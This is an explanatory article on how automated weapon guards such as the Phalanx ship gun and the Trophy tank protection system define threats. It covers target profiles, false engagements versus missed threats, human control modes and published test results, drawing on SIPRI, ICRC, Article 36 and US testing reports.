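# How fielded automated guard and active protection systems define a threat

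## Automated guards and the rules that tell them what to attack

An automated guard is a weapon that monitors the space around something valuable and can fire on an incoming attack without a person aiming it. Navies, armies and border forces have used such weapons for decades. Each relies on a rule, fixed before the weapon is switched on, that defines which sensor readings count as an attack. The people who write the rule have to express it in quantities that a radar or heat camera can measure, without knowing exactly what the weapon will encounter.

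Most of the public record concerns three kinds of guard. A close-in weapon system is a short-range automatic gun or missile mount that protects a ship or a base. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a naval reference page, treats Phalanx, the most numerous model, as a last defence against missiles that have got past all other defences. An active protection system uses sensors and countermeasures to stop rockets and missiles before they hit an armoured vehicle. A robotic sentry is a gun turret that protects a stretch of ground, such as a border or the edge of an air base, by detecting and tracking people or vehicles, and some versions can fire by themselves.

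Public counts of these weapons are old. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. They also listed 17 models of active protection system and three models of robotic sentry, the only one of the three kinds whose software looked for people. The count of 89 countries overstates the spread of close-in weapons because it includes long-range missile defences. In 2017, armed forces were using seven of the 17 protection systems, and one of the three sentries had already been retired.

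Automatic air defence goes back to the Second World War, but the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat made the modern ship gun urgent. Egyptian missile boats sank the ship off Port Said on 21 October 1967, according to the Center for Israel Education's *October 21, 1967*. Lockheed Martin's *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet*, a company history, puts the dead at 47. Until then, fleets had prepared to shoot down manned aircraft, not small, fast missiles flying low over the water. The US Navy had already tested a short-range missile defence that February, according to NavWeaps, so the sinking sped up existing work. A prototype of the Phalanx gun went aboard a US ship in 1973, and the first production guns followed in 1980. Time pressure pushed designers towards automatic fire, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that militaries generally reserve it for attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to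 respond.

### From sensor to force

An automated gun on a ship and an automated sentry on a border fence work through the same sequence. Richard Moyes calls it the "sensor-analysis-force process" in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and a machine compares the data with a stored set of conditions. If the data meet the conditions, the weapon applies force at the place and time the data indicate, without anyone examining the readings first.

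*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists what the sensors can measure, including heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. The analysis that follows is usually simple. In a landmine, it is the compression of a spring. In the systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, software checked whether a signature matched a template in a library. Neither method requires artificial intelligence. People had chosen the software's target types in advance, and it could not learn new ones in the field.

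With most older weapons, a person decides where and when to apply force. A gunner who fires an artillery shell picks a place and time because he believes the enemy will be there, though his intelligence may be bad or the shell may land short. The shell needs no description of the enemy. In Article 36's terms, such a weapon applies force to a "where and when", while an automated guard applies it to a "what". The guard's commander approves a description and switches the guard on, and the place and time of each shot then depend on what comes along and fits the description.

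This moves the human choice earlier but does not remove it. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even a truly autonomous weapon never selects targets wholly automatically, since a person picks the category and the machine finds the members of it. Official texts nonetheless treat picking a category as quite different from picking a target. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such American weapons, an operator who chooses a particular flight of enemy aircraft has chosen a target group, while one who chooses a model of aircraft has not. Similarly, under the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft without legal force from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters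 of its targets. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), states agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years drafting an international instrument, an outcome well short of the binding ban that many of them wanted.

### The profile and the intended target

The stored conditions in the middle of the sequence are called a target profile, the set of conditions, mostly read from sensors, under which a system applies force. An intended target is what the designers and commanders want the system to stop. The two are easy to confuse because manuals and sales brochures normally describe a guard by its intended target ("engages anti-ship missiles"), although the machine contains only the profile.

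Article 36 uses landmines as its example because they show most plainly the gap between a target profile and the intended targets. A typical anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but it explodes when anything presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms, so a farmer, a cow or a truck also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms. This much narrower profile excludes almost anyone on foot, but a loaded farm cart or a school bus can still meet it. It can also miss an intended target, since a light military vehicle may put less than 150 kilograms on the pressure plate. Real mines vary and both figures are only indicative, but at any threshold the profile includes some things that are not intended targets and excludes some that are.

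The mismatch comes from translation, which Moyes describes as having two layers in the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), from the same organisation. Designers first turn a human idea, such as "enemy tank" or "incoming missile", into a pattern that sensors can register. The machine then compares signals from the world with that pattern, and the original idea plays no further part. A richer set of sensors allows a closer translation. A missile defence can combine a radar signature with speed and direction, which together identify a missile far better than weight identifies a soldier. The pattern is still a simplified model that somebody wrote in advance, and Moyes describes it as a bundle of assumptions about the outside world.

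How much the mismatch matters depends on where the system is used. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to hit enemy armour with a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. In a desert that holds only enemy armour, the profile works well. On a road that civilians share, it also matches their cars, and each civilian vehicle in the area lowers the chance that a given shot hits a military one. So a commander needs to know everything that can match the profile, including things nobody meant to attack. If the weapon were tested only on tanks and the commander were told only that it attacks tanks, the commander would not learn that it can also attack civilian cars.

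### Two kinds of error

A guard can fail by using force against something that was not an intended target (a false engagement) or by not acting against a real attack (a missed threat). The Department of Defense calls a false engagement an "unintended engagement," a term that also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage around a proper target.

With a given set of sensors, reducing false engagements tends to increase missed threats, and vice versa. False engagements come from things that match the threat profile but are not intended targets, and missed threats are intended targets that do not match it. Narrowing the profile excludes some things that used to match, which can reduce false engagements but can never reduce missed threats. Widening it has the opposite effect. A designer can narrow the profile without missing more threats only if none of the things newly excluded are real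 attacks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 objects pass a guard in a year and that 10 of them are attacks. A wide profile matches all 10 attacks and 40 harmless objects, while a narrower one matches 8 attacks and 5 harmless objects. The narrower profile prevents 35 false engagements but lets 2 more attacks through. It is the better choice only if one missed attack does less harm than 17.5 false engagements. The better choice will differ between a warship facing a missile that could sink it and a turret facing a person who has wandered up to a fence.

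Better sensors can reduce both errors at once. If a new measurement separates attacks from harmless objects well, designers can add it to the profile and relax an older condition that separated them badly. However, Boulanin and Verbruggen report that target recognition software makes significantly more false detections in worse weather or against cluttered backgrounds, so the same profile may do worse in service than it did on a clear test range.

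No setting brings both errors to zero unless the sensors separate the two groups completely, which is unusual. A guard that never fires makes no false engagements but is useless. The US directive calls for keeping unintended engagements at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and specifies that this does not mean never engaging. Someone has to decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable, because sensor data alone cannot determine that.

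### The limits around the profile

The same target profile can be safe to use in one place and dangerous in another, so armed forces limit its use by place, time and operating mode, and add exclusions. The threat definition is the profile together with these restrictions. For example, an anti-missile profile might apply only within a certain arc and only while the ship is in a dangerous area, with known flight paths excluded.

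In practice, militaries rely heavily on these outer limits. The ICRC found that they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have a human supervising them in real time. Mines are the main exception. They are technically related to these weapons, but armies have used them with far fewer limits on place and time, and the harm to civilians led states to write treaties specifically on mines.

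Article 36 explains why area and duration matter so much. A commander who switches on a guard is predicting what will come near it. The commander knows less about what is there when the area is larger, and that knowledge becomes more out of date the longer the guard is on. The number of engagements also matters. If each engagement has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, a guard that engages twenty times has about a one in three chance of at least one false engagement. The draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

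Limits on where and when a guard may fire also cause it to miss threats. It will not respond to an attack that comes from outside the permitted arc or while it is switched off, however well the attack fits the profile. Rules that withhold fire from protected objects are meant to correct for mismatches between the threat profile and real threats, but they need a profile of the protected objects too. Some of those objects will not match it, and the guard may still fire on them.

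The operating mode determines what a person does once the guard is on. Under human approval, a person must authorise each shot. Under human veto, the guard fires by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With no human, the guard fires unsupervised. Much of the literature follows Human Rights Watch in describing the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" corresponds roughly to human approval, while "autonomous" covers the other two modes. The same machine can often run in more than one mode, so the mode is part of the threat definition rather than the hardware. The term "human veto" can also overstate how much control the supervisor has. An active protection system acts too fast for anyone to review individual shots, so the crew's only veto is to switch the system off.

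Some systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF) to avoid classing friendly aircraft as threats. IFF sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A valid answer marks the aircraft as a friend, but silence does not prove hostility, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be faulty. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is common on missile defences and uncommon on close-in weapons, which without it must rely on the profile and the other limits to keep friendly aircraft safe.

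## Defining a threat by its motion: guns that defend ships

The target profile of the Phalanx gun is short, and most of it is public, which is unusual for a weapon in service. Bob Stoner, a former US Navy sailor, set it out in a 2009 essay for NavWeaps. A search radar on the mount turns 90 times a minute, and software joins the echoes from each object into a track, a running record of where the object is and how it is moving. The software then applies three tests to each track:

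1. Closing: is the object getting nearer to the ship? The software discards anything outbound.
2. Collision: can the object hit the ship? The software works this out from the object's speed and its heading relative to the ship.
3. Speed: is the object moving at a speed between a set minimum and maximum? The gun will not engage anything slower or faster, but the operator can change both limits by hand.

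The gun treats an object as a threat if it passes all three tests. If the crew has switched the gun to automatic, it fires once the object is near enough. The crew of the frigate USS Stark had not switched its gun to automatic when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

The closing test excludes only about half of passing traffic at any moment, because an aircraft that flies past a ship in a straight line spends about half its time approaching. Most of the narrowing comes from the other two tests, a minimum and a maximum speed. The minimum can exclude boats, seabirds and slow helicopters. The purpose of the maximum is less obvious, though it may screen out false radar readings. Neither figure is public. The operator can change both limits and therefore define part of the threat profile on board. Nobody may have tested the gun at the new settings.

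The tests apply to the radar's measurements, which can differ from the object's actual motion. Radar can measure speed from the Doppler effect, a shift in the frequency of the echo from something moving towards or away from it. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, helicopter blades tended to make the original Phalanx radar greatly overestimate how fast a helicopter was approaching. A slow helicopter could therefore have met a speed condition that should have excluded it. The replacement radar in Block 1, the first major upgrade, fixed the problem.

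### What the tests leave out

None of the three tests concerns what the object is, who owns it or what its pilot intends. Phalanx does not read IFF replies, so the gun's own software treats a friendly aircraft the same whether or not its transponder works.

The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video of a Phalanx, on what appears to be a US amphibious ship, turning to follow a Boeing 737 passing overhead. The gun then lowers its barrels while sailors nearby laugh and tell it "no". The aircraft may have been an airliner or a P-8 Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft based on the 737, and the two would produce much the same track on the same flight path. The War Zone saw no real risk to the aircraft, since crews use the fully automatic mode only in very specific combat situations.

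The tests can also exclude a real enemy weapon. In February 1991 Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. Neither came close enough to trigger the ship's Phalanx guns, but Naval Gazing reports that later analysis found Phalanx had been tracking and would have fired if the ship had been threatened. The missiles did not meet the profile because they were not going to hit. For Phalanx, a threat is a threat to the ship that carries it, so an enemy missile heading for a neighbouring ship may not count.

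Some later installations can use information that the gun itself lacks. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* (2003), a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an integrated version in which the ship's command system controls the gun's sensors, operating mode and rules of use. A crew with such a system could withhold fire from an aircraft that other equipment on the ship has identified, though the three tests would still not check a target's identity.

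### "Will hit" or "could hit"

Published accounts disagree about the collision test. According to Stoner's NavWeaps essay, the software checks whether the object can manoeuvre to hit the ship. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it checks whether the object will hit the ship if it follows its predicted path. These two tests can give opposite results for the same aircraft.

The geometry is simple if one treats the ship as a fixed point and subtracts its motion from the object's. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, both as vectors. If the velocity stays constant, the object comes closest to the ship after a time

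t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and its distance from the ship at that moment is

d = |**r** + t**v**|

The closing test checks the sign of the dot product **r** · **v**, which is negative when the object is getting nearer. Under the predicted-path version of the collision test, the object is a threat if d is smaller than some margin around the ship, say 100 m. The manoeuvre version also depends on how hard the object can turn. An object that accelerates sideways at a constant rate a will move about ½at² away from its original line in time t. If that distance is at least d, the object could reach the ship.

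In an invented example, an aircraft 4 km away is flying at 250 m/s on a straight path that will miss the ship by 600 m. It will reach its closest point in about 16 seconds. Under the predicted-path version it is harmless, because 600 m is well outside the margin. But if it turned at 1 g, a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, it could shift about 1,200 m in that time. This is twice the distance needed to hit the ship, so under the manoeuvre version it is a threat. Half a g, roughly what an airliner produces in an ordinary banked turn, would be enough.

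The manoeuvre version's result also changes as the aircraft approaches. The possible shift grows with the square of the time left, so the test is very broad at long range and narrows quickly. At 2 km the same aircraft, still on its straight path, has less than 8 seconds left, and a 1 g turn could move it only about 290 m. Both versions would then class it as harmless.

Stoner's wording is probably nearer the truth. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite Stoner's NavWeaps essay for this passage, so their version looks like a paraphrase rather than independent evidence. A strict predicted-path rule would also suit the job badly. According to the essay, a later upgrade, Block 1A, added software designed to engage targets in hard turns and dives, and the straight-line prediction for a turning missile may point away from the ship for part of its flight. However, the essay's explanation that the software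 considers heading and speed would fit either version, and the actual calculation is not public. The rule may be something in between, such as a predicted path with a generous margin. In the pilot example, the choice of rule could decide whether the gun opens fire.

### From search to firing

Stoner's NavWeaps essay also describes the sequence in automatic mode. The search radar picks up an inbound object at about 10 nautical miles, and the software starts a track and assigns it a priority. At 5 miles the software confirms the threat, and a second, more precise radar locks on. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles. The second radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the gun uses the gap between them to correct its aim. It keeps firing until the target disappears from the radar or breaks up in flight, then turns to the next threat or stops.

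Naval Gazing gives much shorter distances for the same steps. The table lists both sets in kilometres, with the time a missile flying at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, would take to reach the ship from each distance.

| Step | NavWeaps essay | Time left | Naval Gazing | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the object | 18.5 km | 62 s | 5.5 km | 18 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 4.2 km | 14 s |
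| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 1.8 km | 6 s |

Part of the gap may come from different versions of the gun. NavWeaps gives a firing distance of 4,000 yards (about 3.7 km) for Block 1, while Naval Gazing lists its figures with the smaller magazine of the original Block 0. The shorter firing distance fits better with the ammunition's maximum effective range, which NavWeaps gives as about 1.5 km. A round fired when the missile is 1.8 km away would meet it at roughly 1.4 km. FAS lists the official range as classified, so public sources cannot confirm which distance is correct.

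On either set of figures, a crew would have little time to discuss a target. According to Naval Gazing, Phalanx takes about 3 seconds to react to a new target. In early 2024, a Phalanx shot down a hostile missile for the first time, after the missile had come within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. At 300 m/s, it would have been about six seconds from impact.

The firing distance also matters for harmless traffic. Under the manoeuvre version of the collision test, still assuming a 1 g turn, the aircraft in the invented case stops counting as a threat about 2.8 km from the ship. A gun that opens fire at 3.7 km would shoot at it, while a gun that waits until 1.8 km would not. Waiting gives the aircraft time to show that it is only passing. But waiting also leaves less time to correct a miss, and a missile destroyed close to the ship can still spray it with debris and burning fuel.

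When several objects pass the tests, the software has to rank them. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time. Its exact ranking rule is not public, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that close-in weapons generally engage the most imminent threat to the ship first. Time to impact is the natural measure of imminence, and it can rank targets differently than distance does. A missile 9 km away at 680 m/s would arrive in 13 seconds, while one 6 km away at 300 m/s would take 20, so the more distant missile should come first. Ranking does not correct mistakes in the tests. If a harmless aircraft passes them and would reach the ship soonest, the gun will engage it first.

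### Why motion works at sea

An anti-ship missile has to approach a ship to damage it. Its makers can change its shape, paint or engine heat, but it still has to approach. Unlike the weight that sets off a landmine, closing motion is part of what makes a target dangerous. Speed is less closely tied to the danger, but attackers have a strong reason to want it because a fast missile gives the crew less time to respond.

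Few harmless objects in open water head for a ship at several hundred metres per second. Ships and boats are far slower, and an airliner cruising 10 km above the ship stays at least that far away. Boulanin and Verbruggen judge that wrongful engagements and collateral damage are less of a risk at sea than on land. They think this is the main reason the naval Phalanx can engage surface craft while the land version can engage only incoming projectiles.

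Friendly aircraft are the main exception. Large US aircraft carriers have had three Phalanx mounts each, and a jet returning to its carrier approaches fast on a path that ends at the ship. Adjusting the collision test would not help, because the jet will in fact reach the ship. The jet's safety depends on the limits around the profile, especially on whether the crew has left the gun in automatic.

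Early trials supported defining a threat by its motion, but they mainly tested whether the gun would miss real threats. The Navy mounted a prototype on the decommissioned destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship, and the gun shot down all of them. In 1977, aboard USS Bigelow, a Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. These results are good evidence that the gun can tell missiles from background clutter, but weak evidence about how it treats aircraft that fly like a threat but are not one.

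### Slow threats and the operator's camera

Some attackers can move as slowly as harmless traffic, and no setting of the speed limits will separate the two. A small boat loaded with explosives might approach at 20 m/s, or about 40 knots. A propeller-driven drone may fly at around 50 m/s, much like a light aircraft. A helicopter can hover and launch a weapon without closing on the ship. An operator could lower the minimum speed to include the boat and the drone, but the profile would then also include ferries, pleasure craft and private planes.

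Phalanx always had a mode for firing at surface targets under manual control, but Naval Gazing calls that mode primitive and hard to use. Block 1B, which the US Navy first installed in 1999, added a thermal camera on the side of the mount and a video tracker. FAS lists small surface craft, slow-moving aircraft and helicopters among the targets that these additions allowed Phalanx to engage. Raytheon, the manufacturer, says operators at control stations can visually track and identify a target before engaging it.

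Naval Gazing links the new role to the suicide-boat attack on the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000. Until then, the Navy had seemed likely to replace Phalanx with missiles. The attack helped keep the gun in the fleet, but it cannot have prompted the design of Block 1B, which was operational on USS Taylor a month earlier.

Block 1B in effect has two threat definitions. It still uses the radar and the three tests for fast objects, but relies on a person looking at a picture for slow ones. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file (2021) describes automatic detection and engagement for anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, and separately attributes the ability to counter small boats, helicopters and drones to the camera. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) cites a report that early Block 1B guns needed a person to point them at small surface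 targets using the optical sensors.

The two definitions can operate at the same time. In surface mode the gun fires bursts of up to 50 rounds, with a pause after each to check the result. The search radar keeps looking for missiles, and the gun can still engage them automatically. A further upgrade, which Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls Block 1B Baseline 2, included new surface-mode software for targets on or near the water. It is unclear how much the upgrade changed the operator's role.

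Boats and drones are the hardest targets to identify by their motion, but they are slow enough for a person to have time to look at them. A boat at 20 m/s takes 200 seconds to cover 4 km and a drone at 50 m/s takes 80, while a missile at 300 m/s takes 13. Several drones arriving together would leave less time for each. A camera shows a target's shape and heat but not its intent. A boat full of explosives may look like a fishing boat, and the operator then has to judge by other signs, such as whether the crew answers the radio.

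### Goalkeeper and AK-630

Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30 mm gun, does much the same job as Phalanx. Its maker, Thales, describes the whole process as automatic, from surveillance to destruction, including the choice of the next priority target. According to NavWeaps, it can track up to 30 targets and engages the four most urgent. Watts and Bode take the same figures from NavWeaps, but Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* gives the search radar's capacity as 18 targets. The catalogue also gives a response time of 5 to 6 seconds, in which a missile at 300 m/s would travel 1.5 to 1.8 km.

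The most important difference from Phalanx is that Goalkeeper has an IFF function to rule out friendly tracks, according to Seaforces Online, though the Thales description does not mention it. If the report is right, Goalkeeper defines a threat by its motion but excludes tracks identified as friendly, which would protect the returning carrier jet as long as its transponder works.

Goalkeeper handles surface targets in a similar way to Block 1B. A Dutch modernisation programme, which completed sea trials in 2018, added electro-optical tracking. Watts and Bode report that the programme also upgraded the display console so that an operator could manually track and engage fast surface targets.

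Much less is public about the AK-630M, a Russian 30 mm gun that entered service in 1979. Watts and Bode quote a description of it as "completely automatic", with no need for human supervision. Radar, optical and television equipment direct the gun, and one radar can control two mounts at once. The Russian state arms exporter advertises a modernised version for use against targets including anti-ship missiles, aircraft, helicopters, small surface craft, floating mines, and people and firing points on shore. The list does not include the sensor conditions for treating an object as a threat, and the catalogue has no data on the gun's response time or how many targets it can track.

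One automatic profile probably doesn't cover the whole list. A floating mine and a person on a beach don't move like a missile, and according to the catalogue, crews can direct the gun from optical posts when they fire at the shore. Watts and Bode warn that open sources on automation are often vague and sometimes contradict each other. For at least some of these targets, "completely automatic" may describe how the gun aims and fires after a person has chosen what to shoot at.

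## Defining a threat in milliseconds: vehicle protection systems

Even when a Phalanx gun fires at the last moment, the missile is still several seconds from the ship. A tank may have less than half a second, because a soldier can fire at it from a building across the street. Active protection systems use motion tests similar to those ship guns use, but may have to finish them while the rocket travels a few tens of metres. Infantry or civilians are often beside the vehicle.

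Their designers built them mainly to stop two kinds of weapon. A rocket-propelled grenade (RPG) is an unguided rocket that one person fires from the shoulder at short range. An anti-tank guided missile flies much further and corrects its course in flight. Both rely on an explosive warhead, rather than the speed of impact, to get through armour.

### The time budget

The distance a rocket covers while the system reacts is its speed multiplied by the reaction time. A hypothetical rocket flying at 200 m/s travels 60 m in the 300 milliseconds a system might need to detect it, work out its path and get an interceptor to it. If the interceptor has to meet the rocket at least 5 m from the vehicle, the system cannot stop a rocket fired from closer than 65 m. With a reaction time of 50 milliseconds, this minimum distance falls to 15 m.

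Human approval would take up far more of the available time. If a crew member needed one second to notice an alert, judge it and press a button, the rocket would travel another 200 m and the minimum range would rise to 265 m. A rocket fired from 100 m away would hit the tank half a second after launch, before the crew member could respond.

Long-range missiles leave more time to respond. *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a report for the US Congressional Research Service (Feickert, 2016), gives the Russian Konkurs missile a range of 4 km. At 200 m/s, it would take 20 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a person to act if the sensors detected the launch. But the same system also has to stop rockets fired from across the street. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed complete the whole sequence without a person, so designers have to write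 every judgement about what counts as an attack into the software beforehand.

Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away, while a system with a reaction time of 0.5 milliseconds could stop one launched from within 10 m. These figures match their source, Feickert, but leave out his figure for the RPG-7, a very common shoulder-fired rocket, which the slower system could stop from a minimum of 30 to 100 m. Feickert was quoting an older analysis done for Congress, which describes the faster system as nearly 100 times as fast, although its own figures give a ratio of 600.

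The missile figure also cannot come from reaction time alone. A missile would have to fly at about 1,300 m/s to cover 400 m in 300 milliseconds, and most anti-tank missiles fly at a few hundred m/s. The 400 m presumably includes the distance the missile flies during other steps, such as tracking before the reaction begins. Reaction time alone can explain the RPG-7 figure, which implies speeds of 100 to 330 m/s.

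Boulanin and Verbruggen also write that one German system, Rheinmetall's Active Defense System, is known to react in under a millisecond. Feickert attributes that figure to Rheinmetall. The published figures show roughly how little time these systems have to react, but they are a poor basis for comparing products.

### What Trophy's software checks

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, has been in service on Israeli Merkava tanks since 2009, and the US Army has since put it on some of its Abrams tanks. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a datasheet from Rafael's American partner, gives the main steps:

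1. Radar detects an incoming object, and software classifies it.
2. The software tracks the object and calculates where an interceptor could meet it.
3. The system alerts the crew and sends the type of threat and the shooter's position to the vehicle's command network.
4. If the object endangers the vehicle, the system launches the interceptor. Otherwise it does not fire.

The last step depends on predicting the object's path, much like the closest-approach calculation for a ship. According to an analysis that Feickert quotes, most active protection systems treat a round as dangerous if its predicted path enters a protected area around the vehicle.

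A tank's protection system has to classify incoming objects because many fast objects that hit a tank do it no serious harm. None of Phalanx's three tests does this. A rifle bullet would pass any collision test, but the armour will stop it. Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS*, based on an interview with a Rafael executive, mentions bullets and birds as things that should not trigger the system. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that active protection systems identify threats from their speed and trajectory. Trophy's exact criteria for identifying a threat are not public.

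The profile also leaves out some rounds that could destroy the tank. Leonardo DRS lists guided missiles, RPGs, recoilless-rifle rounds and explosive tank shells as the threats Trophy addresses. The list omits the solid metal darts that tanks fire at other tanks, and Breaking Defense explains that current systems cannot stop them. Trophy's threat definition is therefore limited to what the interceptor can defeat.

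Trophy in effect uses a broader definition of a threat for warning than for firing. A rocket that will pass 10 m to the side can trigger an alert without triggering an interceptor. A mistaken alert does less direct harm than a mistaken shot, but it could still lead a crew to fire at a place from which nobody had attacked. The alert includes the shooter's position, and the Rafael executive presented quick retaliation by the whole tank unit as a major benefit.

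Users can adjust some of the limits. In its Trophy datasheet, Leonardo DRS advertises safety zones for friendly troops on the ground and protection zones that the user defines. It does not explain how Trophy handles a rocket that arrives across a safety zone, where the system would have to either let the rocket through or expose the soldiers in the zone to the interception.

A protected area around each vehicle also creates a problem when vehicles travel together, because two tanks 10 m apart could both classify the same rocket as a threat and both fire. According to the analysis that Feickert quotes, the coordination of such systems was largely unsolved, and their radars might interfere with one another.

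### Coverage and countermeasures

Drozd, which the Soviet Union developed between 1977 and 1982, was the first of these systems to enter service. According to Feickert, it had a simple radar on each side of the turret and covered only the forward 60 degrees. The crew could move this arc by turning the turret, so the threat definition depended on where the gun pointed and excluded rockets from behind. Feickert repeats a report that Drozd was 80 per cent successful against RPGs in Afghanistan, but does not give the number of attacks.

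Newer designs cover more directions of attack. Leonardo DRS says Trophy provides all-round coverage, including high angles. Accounts differ for the system on Russia's T-14 tank. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite one source saying it counters only threats from the side and another saying the newer Afghanit system covers the whole hemisphere above the vehicle.

The systems also differ in what they do to the incoming weapon. Hard-kill systems physically strike it, while soft-kill systems jam or blind its guidance. Trophy, a hard-kill system, uses an explosion to shape a small group of metal slugs and drive them at a chosen point on the warhead, to disable the warhead without setting it off. Arena-M, a modern Russian system, launches submunitions from a protected mount on the tank.

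Iron Fist, another Israeli design, combines the two methods. According to its maker's description, which Feickert reproduces, the system first warns of a threat using infrared and radar, then uses jammers and smoke, and fires an interceptor if needed. The interceptor explodes near the incoming weapon to destroy it or knock it off course. The maker also listed solid tank rounds among the threats Iron Fist could stop, while the system was still in development.

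The countermeasure affects how wide the profile can reasonably be. Releasing smoke at a bird wastes a canister, but firing an explosive interceptor at one could injure somebody. A system with both could use a wide profile for smoke and a narrow one for the interceptor, although it is unclear from the published descriptions whether Iron Fist does. Jamming has drawbacks too. Feickert notes that jammers have to suit the particular guidance system, and that some US jammers used against roadside bombs cut off American soldiers' own radios.

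Intercepting a rocket very close to the vehicle saves time and reduces the danger to people nearby, but exposes the armour to more blast and debris. Iron Curtain, an American design, stopped rockets within inches of the vehicle. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that even successful interceptions regularly damaged the armour of the Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier. Iron Curtain also had trouble in low light and simulated rain, and the Army did not select it.

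### What the tests measured

Early independent results were poor. In legislation for 2008, Congress ordered live-fire tests of American and foreign systems. Feickert reports that the Army found that none was mature enough to field and that the tests did not support industry's claims. In 2013, American, British and Canadian evaluators still judged the technology too risky. Army officials told Feickert in 2016 that the risks had not changed since then, but the threats on the battlefield had. They were willing to accept the same errors because missing a threat had become more dangerous.

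The best-known figure in Trophy's favour is that US testers fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times without a kill. It appears in Breaking Defense's interview with the Rafael executive, so it is best read as the maker's account. The tank's survival depends on its armour as well as on Trophy, so the figure does not show how many of the 48 rounds Trophy intercepted. Forty-eight shots are also too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent.

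The shots may belong to the first phase of the Army's tests, which ended in September 2017. DOT&E says each system went through up to 50 live-fire events in that phase. About 70 per cent measured basic performance, and the rest used more realistic surroundings. Trophy countered most of the threats in simple scenarios. Defense Daily quotes the testing office as finding that Trophy could counter two of the three classes of threat. The conditions helped Trophy, because most shots were fired at a tank hull that did not power the system, and contractors did much of the setting up.

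According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2019, the Army and Marine Corps ran 62 live-fire tests in the harder second phase, some with background clutter, rain or concrete walls. Clutter and walls are useful additions because they can create false radar echoes, which can delay detection or look like incoming rounds. A tank platoon also drove and fired with Trophy aboard. Testers then launched four inert RPGs at the system to check that it had kept its calibration.

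The detailed results are classified. DOT&E later disclosed that the Army had bought Trophy urgently without officially documenting its operational requirements, which had affected test planning. The first plan for tests on a newer Abrams model left out relevant threats that US intelligence agencies had identified. Without written requirements, testers have no agreed list of what the system must stop, so the success rate depends heavily on what they choose to fire at it.

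Later summaries are favourable but vague. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* found that Trophy effectively intercepted most threats in basic range conditions in fiscal 2021. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* again reported that Trophy intercepted most threats in 2022, and that the tank's armour adequately protected the crew. These results concern missed threats. For false engagements, Leonardo DRS claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number.

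Iron Fist did worse at first, mainly because of hardware and power problems rather than its threat definition. In 2018 tests on the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, it intercepted threats inconsistently. DOT&E mainly blamed interceptors that failed to go off and power failures at the launcher. The Bradley model then in service did not generate enough electricity to run the system.

Iron Fist's performance had improved by 2022, though DOT&E still found deficiencies in its effectiveness. The Defense Post's *US Army Tests Improved Active Protection System on Bradley* reports better durability and effectiveness in another round of live-fire tests. Breaking Defense's *Army inks Iron Fist buy for Bradley fleet* (2024) reports that the Army bought small quantities for its Bradleys.

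### Combat in Gaza and Lebanon

The usual evidence that Trophy works in combat comes from Israel's wars of 2006 and 2014. In Lebanon in 2006, before Trophy was in service, missiles reportedly hit about 50 Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20, causing 23 crew casualties. Feickert cites an assessment that found no confirmed loss of an Israeli tank in Gaza in 2014, when some of the tanks had Trophy. In the same war, an RPG killed seven soldiers in an old M113 troop carrier.

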